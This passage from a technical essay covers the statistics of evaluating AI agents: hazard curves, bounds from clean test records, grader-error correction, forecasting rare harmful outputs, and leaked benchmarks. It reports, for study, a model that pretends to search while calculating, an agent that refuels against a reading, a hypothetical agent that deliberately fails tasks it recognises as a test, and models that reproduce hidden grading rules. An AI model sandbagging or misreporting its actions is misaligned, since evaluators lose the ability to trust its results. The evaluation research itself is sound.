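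Random errors in the human times probably also hide a rising hazard, because they flatten the success curves, and flatter curves are further apart horizontally. When Zhao applied a rough correction, the median 1/k for leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the 228-task set and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the 170-task set.

Even if the estimates are right, they are evidence of a rising hazard within a task only if the prefix assumption holds, meaning that a short task behaves like the opening part of a longer one. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 66% of two-hour tasks, and all tasks of the same length are equally difficult. These figures fit a Weibull curve with k = 2. Under the prefix assumption, the agent has a 90% chance of getting through the first hour of a two-hour task and, if it does, a 73% chance of getting through the second, so the hazard rises.

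But a two-hour task might be harder from the start. A program with twice as many parts has about four times as many pairs of parts that could conflict. The agent might then have an 81% chance of getting through each hour of the two-hour task, which also gives 66% overall. The hazard would be constant within the task but higher than in a one-hour task, so difficulty would have grown faster than human time. We can't tell these explanations apart from repeated runs at one length, but we could by inspecting the work after the first hour. Under the prefix assumption, 10% of runs would already have gone wrong, compared with 19% if the whole task is harder.

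Researchers can also build the same task at several lengths. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, such as eight for finding and buying a pair of headphones. They lengthened tasks either by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several independent tasks together.

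Inserting steps shows how difficulty grows with length, but it doesn't test the prefix assumption, because the longer task no longer begins with the whole shorter task. A joined task begins with a complete shorter task, although the agent reads all the instructions at the start and might plan differently. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models, and found that planning errors and memory failures became the dominant failures as tasks got longer. Both explanations may be partly right, since forgetting an instruction partway through would make the hazard rise during a run, while a bad initial plan would make a long task harder from the start.

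### When the record includes the step

A more direct approach is to record when each run fails. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did this with a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered a child one sweet immediately or two for waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or claim a small reward, which ended the episode. Agents that waited through all 20 steps received a larger reward, and their records are right-censored at step 20. The researchers tested eight language models under 64 combinations of conditions, in 84,540 episodes.

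Averaged over the conditions, 17.6% of agents claimed the reward early, and 6.2% did so at the first step. The researchers would have estimated a risk of about 1% per step if they had known only how many agents were still waiting at the end and had assumed a constant hazard. That estimate would have been too low for the first step and too high for later steps, where the risk averaged about 0.7%. With a record of every step, they could estimate the survival curve by the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of agents that got through each step and doesn't assume a formula for the curve.

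The combined hazard curve is still misleading because the models differ. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. An agent using either of the last two models is not safe just because it resists the first temptation, though a reader who saw only the combined curve might conclude that it is.

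The researchers also fitted a regression for the odds of claiming at each step, with a separate baseline for every step. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult. Requiring it to question itself before acting raised the odds by 10%, and letting it see what other agents were doing made no detectable difference. These figures come from small or older models playing an artificial game, so they are weak evidence about current agents doing real work, though the method would transfer more easily.

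It is easy to tell when a failure happens in this game because claiming the reward is a single action that ends the episode. In ordinary work, an agent may make a mistake long before anyone notices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The median fault appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs from one collection, the fault came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, so a hazard calculated from the labels would rise too late. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it.

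This study can't be used to estimate a hazard because it includes only runs that failed. Calculating the risk at a given stage also requires counting the runs that got through that stage safely. In addition, 45% of the hand-crafted failures in the same collection were crashes in which the model provider's content filter stopped the run and the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written. In a study of agents' mistakes, such a crash is a competing cause of failure, and counting it as a mistake would overstate the late hazard.

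The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor substitute for the length of the task. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which longer runs were more likely to fail overall but less likely to fail among tasks of equal difficulty. Hard tasks cause both long runs and failures. When difficulty is equal, a longer run may mean that the agent did more checking.

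### Experiments that set the number of steps

Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from an error in carrying out the steps.

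If a model has the same probability p of completing every step correctly and can't recover from an error, its 50% horizon is ln 0.5/ln p, or 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the horizon. But the models' accuracy did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet the share of its runs with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

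The researchers suspected that accuracy might fall because the text in front of the model gets longer, or because the model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when all the previous answers were correct. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors increased.

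These results have different implications for the hazard, which describes only runs that have not yet failed. A decline in accuracy after a perfect history means that the hazard is rising. The effect of earlier mistakes can't change the risk of the first one, but it matters for tasks in which an agent can recover from an error, because it makes recovery less likely. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy at each turn whether or not the running total was already wrong, so their accuracy curves mix the two effects, but the experiment with invented histories separates them.

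Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such sensitivity to earlier mistakes. The researchers then asked several reasoning models to add up many numbers in a single turn, and searched for the largest number of steps that each could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The search scored answers only as right or wrong, and the researchers chose the lengths, so this pass-or-fail test avoided the usual confusion between a task's length and its type. But adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and the scoring gave no credit to a model that corrected its own error.

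### Runs cut short by a budget

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators often stop them early. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) considers an evaluator who wants to predict, before each task, an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to complete it. Here T is the time to success instead of the time to failure. The bounds should hold for, say, 90% of tasks, but the evaluator can run an average of only 15 interactions per task.

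One method decides at random whether to run each task up to its bound or not at all. If the agent fails to finish within the bound, the miss also stands in for tasks that were not run, so a miss on a task with a one-in-eight chance of selection counts as eight. The method also uses a statistical model to estimate the chance of a miss on the tasks it skips, with a correction that prevents errors in the model from biasing the average. It lengthens later bounds when the estimated miss rate exceeds 10% and shortens them when the rate is lower.

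How the bounds are adjusted depends only on whether the agent finished in time, which is a current status record with the bound as its inspection point. The method runs randomly chosen tasks, so it meets the requirement of independent inspection. The table gives the results for logs of software tasks, averaged over ten repetitions with 1,000 tasks each.

| Method | Bounds that held (target 90%) | Average bound |
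|---|---|---|
| Predictions without adjustment | 81.7% | 80 interactions |
| Simpler adjustment for unobserved outcomes | 97.4% | 258 |
| Method of Lotan and colleagues | 89.5% | 113 |

Without adjustment, the bounds fail almost twice as often as they should. The simpler adjustment makes them more than twice as long as necessary. The new method comes close to the target, but with this budget an evaluator could run only about one task in eight for as long as the average bound. The guarantee applies to the average over a long series of tasks, so the bounds could be too short for one type of task and too long for another.

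In the software experiment, Lotan and colleagues used the number of entries in each log, whether or not the agent had solved the problem, instead of time to success. They excluded logs with more than 300 entries. The experiment is therefore a good test of the adjustment but not of how long agents take to succeed. Real data on time to success would include tasks that the agent would never complete, like the immune units in a cure model. If these make up more than 10% of tasks, no finite upper bound on time to success can hold for 90% of tasks.

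Step records and repeated runs are most informative together. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 40 times on the same eight-hour task and records when each fault occurs. Differences between tasks can't affect the result, and the evaluator doesn't need to use short tasks to estimate how often the agent fails early in a long one. If 20 runs fail in the first half and 10 of the remaining 20 fail in the second, the hazard is about the same in both halves, since 50% of the runs still going fail in each. A falling hazard would still be ambiguous, because an agent that plans well in some runs and badly in others produces the same mixture of hazards as a set of tasks that vary in difficulty.

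## Tests with few or no failures

Comparing the hazard in the two halves of a task takes dozens of failures. An evaluator may finish a test without seeing any if the agent is reliable, or if the test looks for a rare and dangerous kind of failure. Suppose an agent attempts 300 different tasks once each and succeeds at all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but that doesn't mean the agent never fails.

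As with devices, EM gives no useful answer when nothing fails, because the estimated failure rate keeps falling towards zero. Suppose each run counts as one unit of time. If the analyst stops EM when the rate changes by less than one in a million per cycle, it returns a rate of about 0.001. With a threshold a hundred times smaller, it returns about 0.0001. The number of runs cancels out of the calculation, so three runs without a failure would give the same answers as three million.

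The usual standard error is also uninformative. Survivors add no curvature to the log-likelihood, so when every unit survives, the observed information is zero and the standard error is infinite. The expected information, t²/(e^(λt) − 1) per unit, grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so using it instead gives a standard error of zero.

### An upper bound from a clean record

A clean record can still rule out high failure rates. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

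(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were higher than the 95% upper bound p, n tests would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
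| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

An evaluator who wants an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails. The agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is one in 20,000, the agent has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If it is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

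Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so they provide less evidence than runs of different tasks. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a rule that an agent never broke in 456 runs, spread over 114 tasks. The upper bound on the violation rate is 2.6% if each task counts once, but about 0.7% if every run counts as independent. The bound applies only to the rule as written. Another rule required the agent to check usage before refuelling. The agent never broke it in 181 runs, but in one of them it checked usage and then refuelled despite what the reading showed.

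A test with no failures is weak evidence when the failure is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that refuses all of 520 harmful prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark. This result reduces the odds that the model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but it reduces the odds of 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Reducing the odds of 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, all refused.

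For a dangerous task with several stages, evaluators can test each stage separately, hoping that the agent fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. Its chance of success could still be nearly 9% per stage, which makes the chance of four successes in a row about 6 in 100,000. An evaluator might want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results give that confidence for a campaign of up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in a real campaign than it was in the test, even after learning from earlier attempts.

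### Three priors on the same 300 runs

Bayesian estimates of the failure rate stay above zero even when nothing fails, and Balakrishnan and Ling recommended them for highly reliable devices. But with no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. One common type of prior acts like results from earlier runs. If it is equivalent to a failures and b successes, then after n new runs without a failure, the posterior mean of the failure rate is a/(a + b + n).

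The uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the test results. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each. OpenAI researchers used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) to avoid estimates of zero. The optimistic prior in the table adds one failure and 10,000 successes, and might suit someone who trusts the record of a similar agent.

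| Prior | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound | Chance that the next 1,000 runs are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33% | 0.99% | 23% |
| Jeffreys | 0.17% | 0.64% | 48% |
| Optimistic | 0.0097% | 0.029% | 91% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 34, although they are based on the same 300 runs. The optimistic estimate was 0.0100% before the test, so the runs barely changed it.

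### The worst prior consistent with what is believed

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, often can't justify a complete prior. They may have good evidence for only one statement, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses, of all the priors consistent with that statement, the one that gives the worst answer to the question at hand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this prior for predicting whether the software will handle its next m uses without failing.

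Suppose there were no failures in k runs. The worst prior puts all of the 90% at a single failure rate x, which is at most one in 10,000, and all of the remaining 10% at a single higher rate y. The chance that the next m runs are clean is then

[0.9(1 − x)^(k + m) + 0.1(1 − y)^(k + m)] / [0.9(1 − x)^k + 0.1(1 − y)^k].

The worst x is one in 10,000, the highest value the belief allows. With k = 300 and m = 1,000, the worst y is about 0.16%. It is not 100%, because software that always fails could not have passed the test. Software with a 0.16% failure rate has a 62% chance of passing the first 300 runs but only a 20% chance of passing the next 1,000.

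With these values, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are clean is 86%, slightly more than the 81% that the same belief would have guaranteed without the 300 test runs. No number of clean runs could raise the figure above 90.5%, because the belief allows the failure rate to be exactly one in 10,000. To do better, the assessor would need evidence for a stronger belief about lower rates.

Salako and Muhammad point out that a prior is conservative only for a particular question, so an assessor who wanted an upper bound on the failure rate would have to find a different worst-case prior. This calculation also assumes that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, software with a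 high failure rate can easily run through a long test without failing. Their version of the method lets the assessor's stated beliefs include doubts about independence.

### When grading errors outnumber failures

This section has so far assumed that every recorded failure is real. But evaluators often use another AI model to grade runs, and that model makes mistakes. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of the time, and the grader flags 80% of real failures but also 1% of successes. The table shows the expected results of 100,000 runs.

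| | Flagged as failures | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real successes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

About 93% of the recorded failures are false, and the recorded failure rate is nearly eleven times the real one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that the education company MagicSchool had this problem. One of the company's remedies was a panel of AI graders that clears a response if any one of them passes it. A panel of two graders that made mistakes independently would cut the false flags in the table from 999 to about 10, but it would also catch 64 real failures instead of 80. Similar graders tend to make the same mistakes, so the real reduction in false flags would probably be smaller.

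An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader flags and f the share of successes that it flags. Then

recorded rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for errors in medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. In the example, the formula gives (0.01079 − 0.01)/(0.8 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

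With 300 runs instead of 100,000, the formula gives a negative failure rate 37% of the time. The expected number of flags is about three. Four flags give an estimate of 0.42%, four times the true rate, and two flags give −0.42%. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which uses the same correction to find faults in machinery from vibrations, replaces negative estimates with zero. Zero is a possible failure rate, but here it would be no more informative than the negative estimate.

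More runs reduce chance variation but do not correct a wrong value of f. If the evaluator believes that f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the 100,000 runs give an estimate of 0.23%, more than double the true rate. If the evaluator believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. To measure f with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the evaluator would need to test the grader on about 250,000 known successful runs. It is much easier to have people check the 1,079 flagged runs, count the 80 real failures and divide by s.

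The formula also fails if s equals f, because it then divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the test is then equally likely to be positive whether or not the condition is present, so its results carry no information about how common the condition is. If s is only slightly larger than f, the formula gives an answer, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the answer is unstable and its confidence interval can be very wide.

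If a grader catches only one failure in five, 300 runs without a flag give an upper bound of about 5% on the true failure rate, instead of the 1% they would give if it caught every failure. The evaluator can calculate this bound only if people have checked enough runs to estimate how many failures the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied AI graders of customer transactions, concludes that without such checks a recorded rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate.

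### Why a 99% time horizon needs so many tasks

Broken tasks and wrong answer keys have the same effect as a grader that marks successes as failures. If 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible because of a mistake, even a perfect agent scores 98%. Its success rate is below 99% at every task length, so its estimated 99% time horizon is zero. In its January 2026 note, METR gives this as the reason errors must affect far fewer than 1% of tasks.

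METR wants about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, which is more than the 228 in its whole suite. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of the 300. Even this many tasks would give only a rough estimate, since an agent with a true success rate of 98% would fail three or fewer about 15% of the time. The tasks must be diverse because an agent may consistently fail at one unusual kind of task that comes up in actual use, and 300 variations on a few themes may not include that kind.

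### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Some failures are too rare to count directly, no matter how good the grading is. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, simulating a million conversations this way has only about a 10% chance of producing such a failure.

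Their forecasts for more common misbehaviour were usually within a factor of five of the rate after release, but some were much further off. For example, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

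Forecasting behaviour that never appeared in the test requires extrapolation. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it gets a harmful answer. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fit one and extend it to rarer queries.

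Along the line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the evaluator has tested 1,000 queries and the factor is two thirds.

| Queries considered | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
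| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that ask Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

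Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They always drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries in response to the model, and the experiments did not test whether the forecasts would still be accurate in that case.

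### Making the failures more common

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the compute needed by sampling from a version of the model that they altered to be less safe. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right result on average.

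With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 as accurately as direct sampling could with 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that small changes in wording had large effects. For one request, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A low estimate for one phrasing therefore doesn't guarantee a low probability for another.

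The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI grader. If the original model has a kind of harmful answer that the altered model hardly ever gives, 500 samples will probably not include it, and the estimate will be too low without any warning. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 direct samples per query, which is far too few to confirm an estimate of one in 7 million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and gives more of the budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

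Researchers can also change the inputs instead of the model. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take 10 million ordinary samples. They tested small models on variations of school maths problems and found that failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. They needed up to 156 times fewer runs when they learned which inputs cause failures, tested those more often and corrected for the imbalance. But their procedure needs some failures to learn from. If a round of testing finds none, they choose inputs for the next round as before. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures.

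In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme behaviour in steps. To find how often a model writes an excessively long answer, they might take the longest tenth of its answers, search nearby prompts for answers at least that long, and repeat. Three steps reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. However, the researchers constructed the distribution of prompts themselves, so they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

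### The comparison with accelerated testing

Accelerated tests of devices also make failures more common, but the engineer has to assume a formula that links temperature to failure rate. Angell and colleagues do not need one, because they can calculate how probable each answer was under both versions of the model.

Jones and colleagues do need a formula, which is their straight line. They add no stress to the model, but they assume that the trend among the ten highest scores continues among queries too rare to appear in the test. They could check this assumption up to 90,000 queries, but a service that handles a billion queries a day would need a forecast that reaches about 10,000 times further.

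Like an accelerated test, such a forecast can also miss a cause of failure that is present only in normal use. For example, a language model might misbehave only when a query contains a particular phrase. If no test query contains that phrase, the line could fit the ten highest scores perfectly and the forecast could still miss these failures.

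## A worked plan for an AI evaluation that can be used once

This section uses an invented example. A laboratory has written 120 secret tasks to test one AI agent. A skilled person needs 1 hour for each of the first 40 tasks, 4 hours for each of the next 40 and 16 hours for each of the last 40. The agent attempts each task once, after which the laboratory treats the tasks as exposed and won't use them on another model. The agent fails 6 of the 1-hour tasks, 18 of the 4-hour tasks and 34 of the 16-hour tasks.

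### Three curves through the same results

The simplest model gives the agent a constant failure rate λ per human-hour. The likelihood peaks where its slope is zero, which here means

6 × 1/(e^λ − 1) + 18 × 4/(e^(4λ) − 1) + 34 × 16/(e^(16λ) − 1) = 34 × 1 + 22 × 4 + 6 × 16.

The failures contribute the terms on the left and the successes those on the right. The terms on the right add up to 218. The solution is λ = 0.133, so the half-life is ln 2/0.133, or 5.2 hours. The information formula for a constant rate gives a total information of about 2,574 for the 120 tasks, so the standard error of λ is 0.020. The 95% interval is 0.094 to 0.172 for λ and 4.0 to 7.3 hours for the half-life.

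The next table compares this model with a Weibull curve and the log-logistic curve that METR uses. The fitted Weibull shape is 0.87 (standard error 0.15), and the fitted log-logistic slope is 1.25 (standard error 0.23).

| | Observed | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 40 tasks of 1 hour | 6 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Failures in 40 tasks of 4 hours | 18 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
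| Failures in 40 tasks of 16 hours | 34 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 50% horizon | | 5.2 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 80% horizon | | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Failure rate at 5 minutes | | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Success rate at 64 hours | | 0.02% | 0.16% | 3.3% |

Every prediction is within two tasks of the observed count. The Weibull curve fits slightly better than the constant-hazard curve, but its extra parameter would improve the fit by at least this much about 39% of the time even if the hazard were constant.

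Outside the tested range, the curves give different predictions. In a thousand 5-minute jobs, the agent would be expected to fail 7, 11 or 20 times, depending on the curve. At 64 hours, the predicted success rate is 1 in 5,000 with a constant hazard, about 1 in 600 with the Weibull curve and 1 in 30 with the log-logistic curve.

### What the results support

The laboratory can report the success rates at the three lengths without choosing a curve. They are 85% at 1 hour (exact 95% interval 70% to 94%), 55% at 4 hours (38% to 71%) and 15% at 16 hours (6% to 30%).

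It can also report a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, because that is within the tested range. A straight line between the observed rates at 4 and 16 hours, on a logarithmic time axis, crosses 50% at 4.8 hours, close to the estimates from the curves. The Weibull fit gives an interval of 3.5 to 7.0 hours, which is slightly wider, relative to its estimate, than the constant-hazard interval.

The 120 results do not show whether the agent's hazard rises or falls during a task. A Weibull shape of 0.87 seems to suggest that it falls, but in Zhao's frailty model, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.25 is possible only if the hazard rises within each task. The intervals for both estimates include 1, and a larger test with one run per task would still not separate differences between tasks from changes during a task.

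### How the half-life could be wrong

The interval of 4.0 to 7.3 hours accounts only for chance. It assumes that the laboratory chose tasks without regard to how hard they would be for this agent, that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, that no tasks have leaked, and that the agent works as it would in real use. The table shows how the half-life would change if each assumption were wrong by a made-up amount.

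| Problem | Assumed size | Corrected half-life | Error in the reported 5.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners picked 16-hour tasks that looked manageable | A random draw would have given 4 passes instead of 6 | 4.7 hours | Too long |
| Tasks from one family fail together | 30 families of four tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 | 5.2 hours, interval 3.7 to 8.7 | Interval too narrow |
| Tasks leaked | The agent would have failed 3 of its 6 passes at 16 hours without the leak | 4.4 hours | Too long |
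| The agent recognised the test and held back | It deliberately failed one in ten of the tasks it could have passed | 6.3 hours | Too short |

### Choosing tasks after seeing results

Examiners may want to see some results before they decide which lengths to test next. This is less risky than it sounds. Engineers who test explosive devices deliberately use earlier results to choose the next stress level, so that they don't waste units on levels at which nearly all or nearly none fire. *Gonogo* (Roediger, 2020) describes software for such tests and notes that a US military standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-331D, has an appendix on the statistics of one-shot devices.

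These tests can have three phases. The first continues until the results overlap, meaning that a device fails to fire at a higher stress than one at which another device fired. Without overlap, the slope of the curve has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. The second phase picks the stresses that add the most information about the whole curve, and the third homes in on one chosen level, such as the stress at which 90% of devices fire. Roediger shows a simulated test in which the three phases use 10, 6 and 15 devices.

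Choosing lengths this way does not change the likelihood, because the chance that the agent fails a randomly drawn 4-hour task is F(4), whatever results led the examiners to choose that length. The laboratory can therefore fit the same curves as before, but the intervals for the three success rates would no longer be exact.

The estimates become biased when examiners choose particular tasks based on earlier results. Suppose the agent fails the first ten 16-hour tasks, and the examiners, worried that the test is too hard, fill the remaining places with tasks that look easier. The inspection point then depends on T, because the long tasks are unusually easy for their length. The estimated success rate at 16 hours is too high and the estimated half-life is too long. If the examiners looked for harder tasks after a run of successes, both estimates would be too low.

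Statisticians have methods for dependent inspection, but each needs information that one-shot results don't contain. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Nonparametric estimation of current status data with dependent censoring*, recover the distribution of failure times using a copula, a formula for how strongly two quantities tend to be high or low together. The analyst must fully specify the copula between inspection points and failure times in advance, so the method shows only how sensitive the answer is to the assumed dependence. *Copula-based Cox models for dependent current status data with a cure fraction* extends the approach to populations in which some units can never fail.

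It is easier to prevent the problem by drawing tasks at random within each length. If examiners must use judgment, they should write down what they knew when they chose each task. An analyst can then compare tasks that looked alike to the examiners, which removes the bias if the notes are complete.

### Families of tasks

The laboratory might write its tasks in families, for example four variations on repairing a damaged database. An agent that can't repair one will probably fail the others too. With four tasks per family and a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. The 120 tasks then carry about as much information as 63 independent ones. Writing one task for each of 120 families would avoid the problem, but adding more variations to the same 30 families would help little.

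Medical researchers face the same issue when they study inherited diseases. Zhong and Cook (2017), in *Second-Order Estimating Equations for Clustered Current Status Data from Family Studies*, estimate the disease risk and the dependence within families together. They also account for the fact that researchers often recruit families because a member has the disease. A laboratory selects in a similar way if it builds task families around tasks that earlier agents failed. If the new agent has similar weaknesses, its failure rate on these families will be higher than on tasks in general.

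### Leaked tasks

A leak usually makes an agent look better than it is. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, was for a time one of the most cited tests of coding agents. Its tasks come from public software projects, so the solutions were online from the start. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible because their graders checked for details missing from the instructions.

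The same audit also found flawed tasks, which lower scores. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their graders or descriptions. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. The increase in score from leaked tasks can't be assumed to cancel the decrease from broken ones.

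Keeping the grader secret is not enough either. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks have hidden grading rules. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read during the run. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 out of 66 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 6 out of 66 for Kimi-K3. On a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the exact ranges that the hidden grader allowed for all four voices. Textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so a single match like this could be a good guess, but the large difference between the two versions is harder to explain by guessing.

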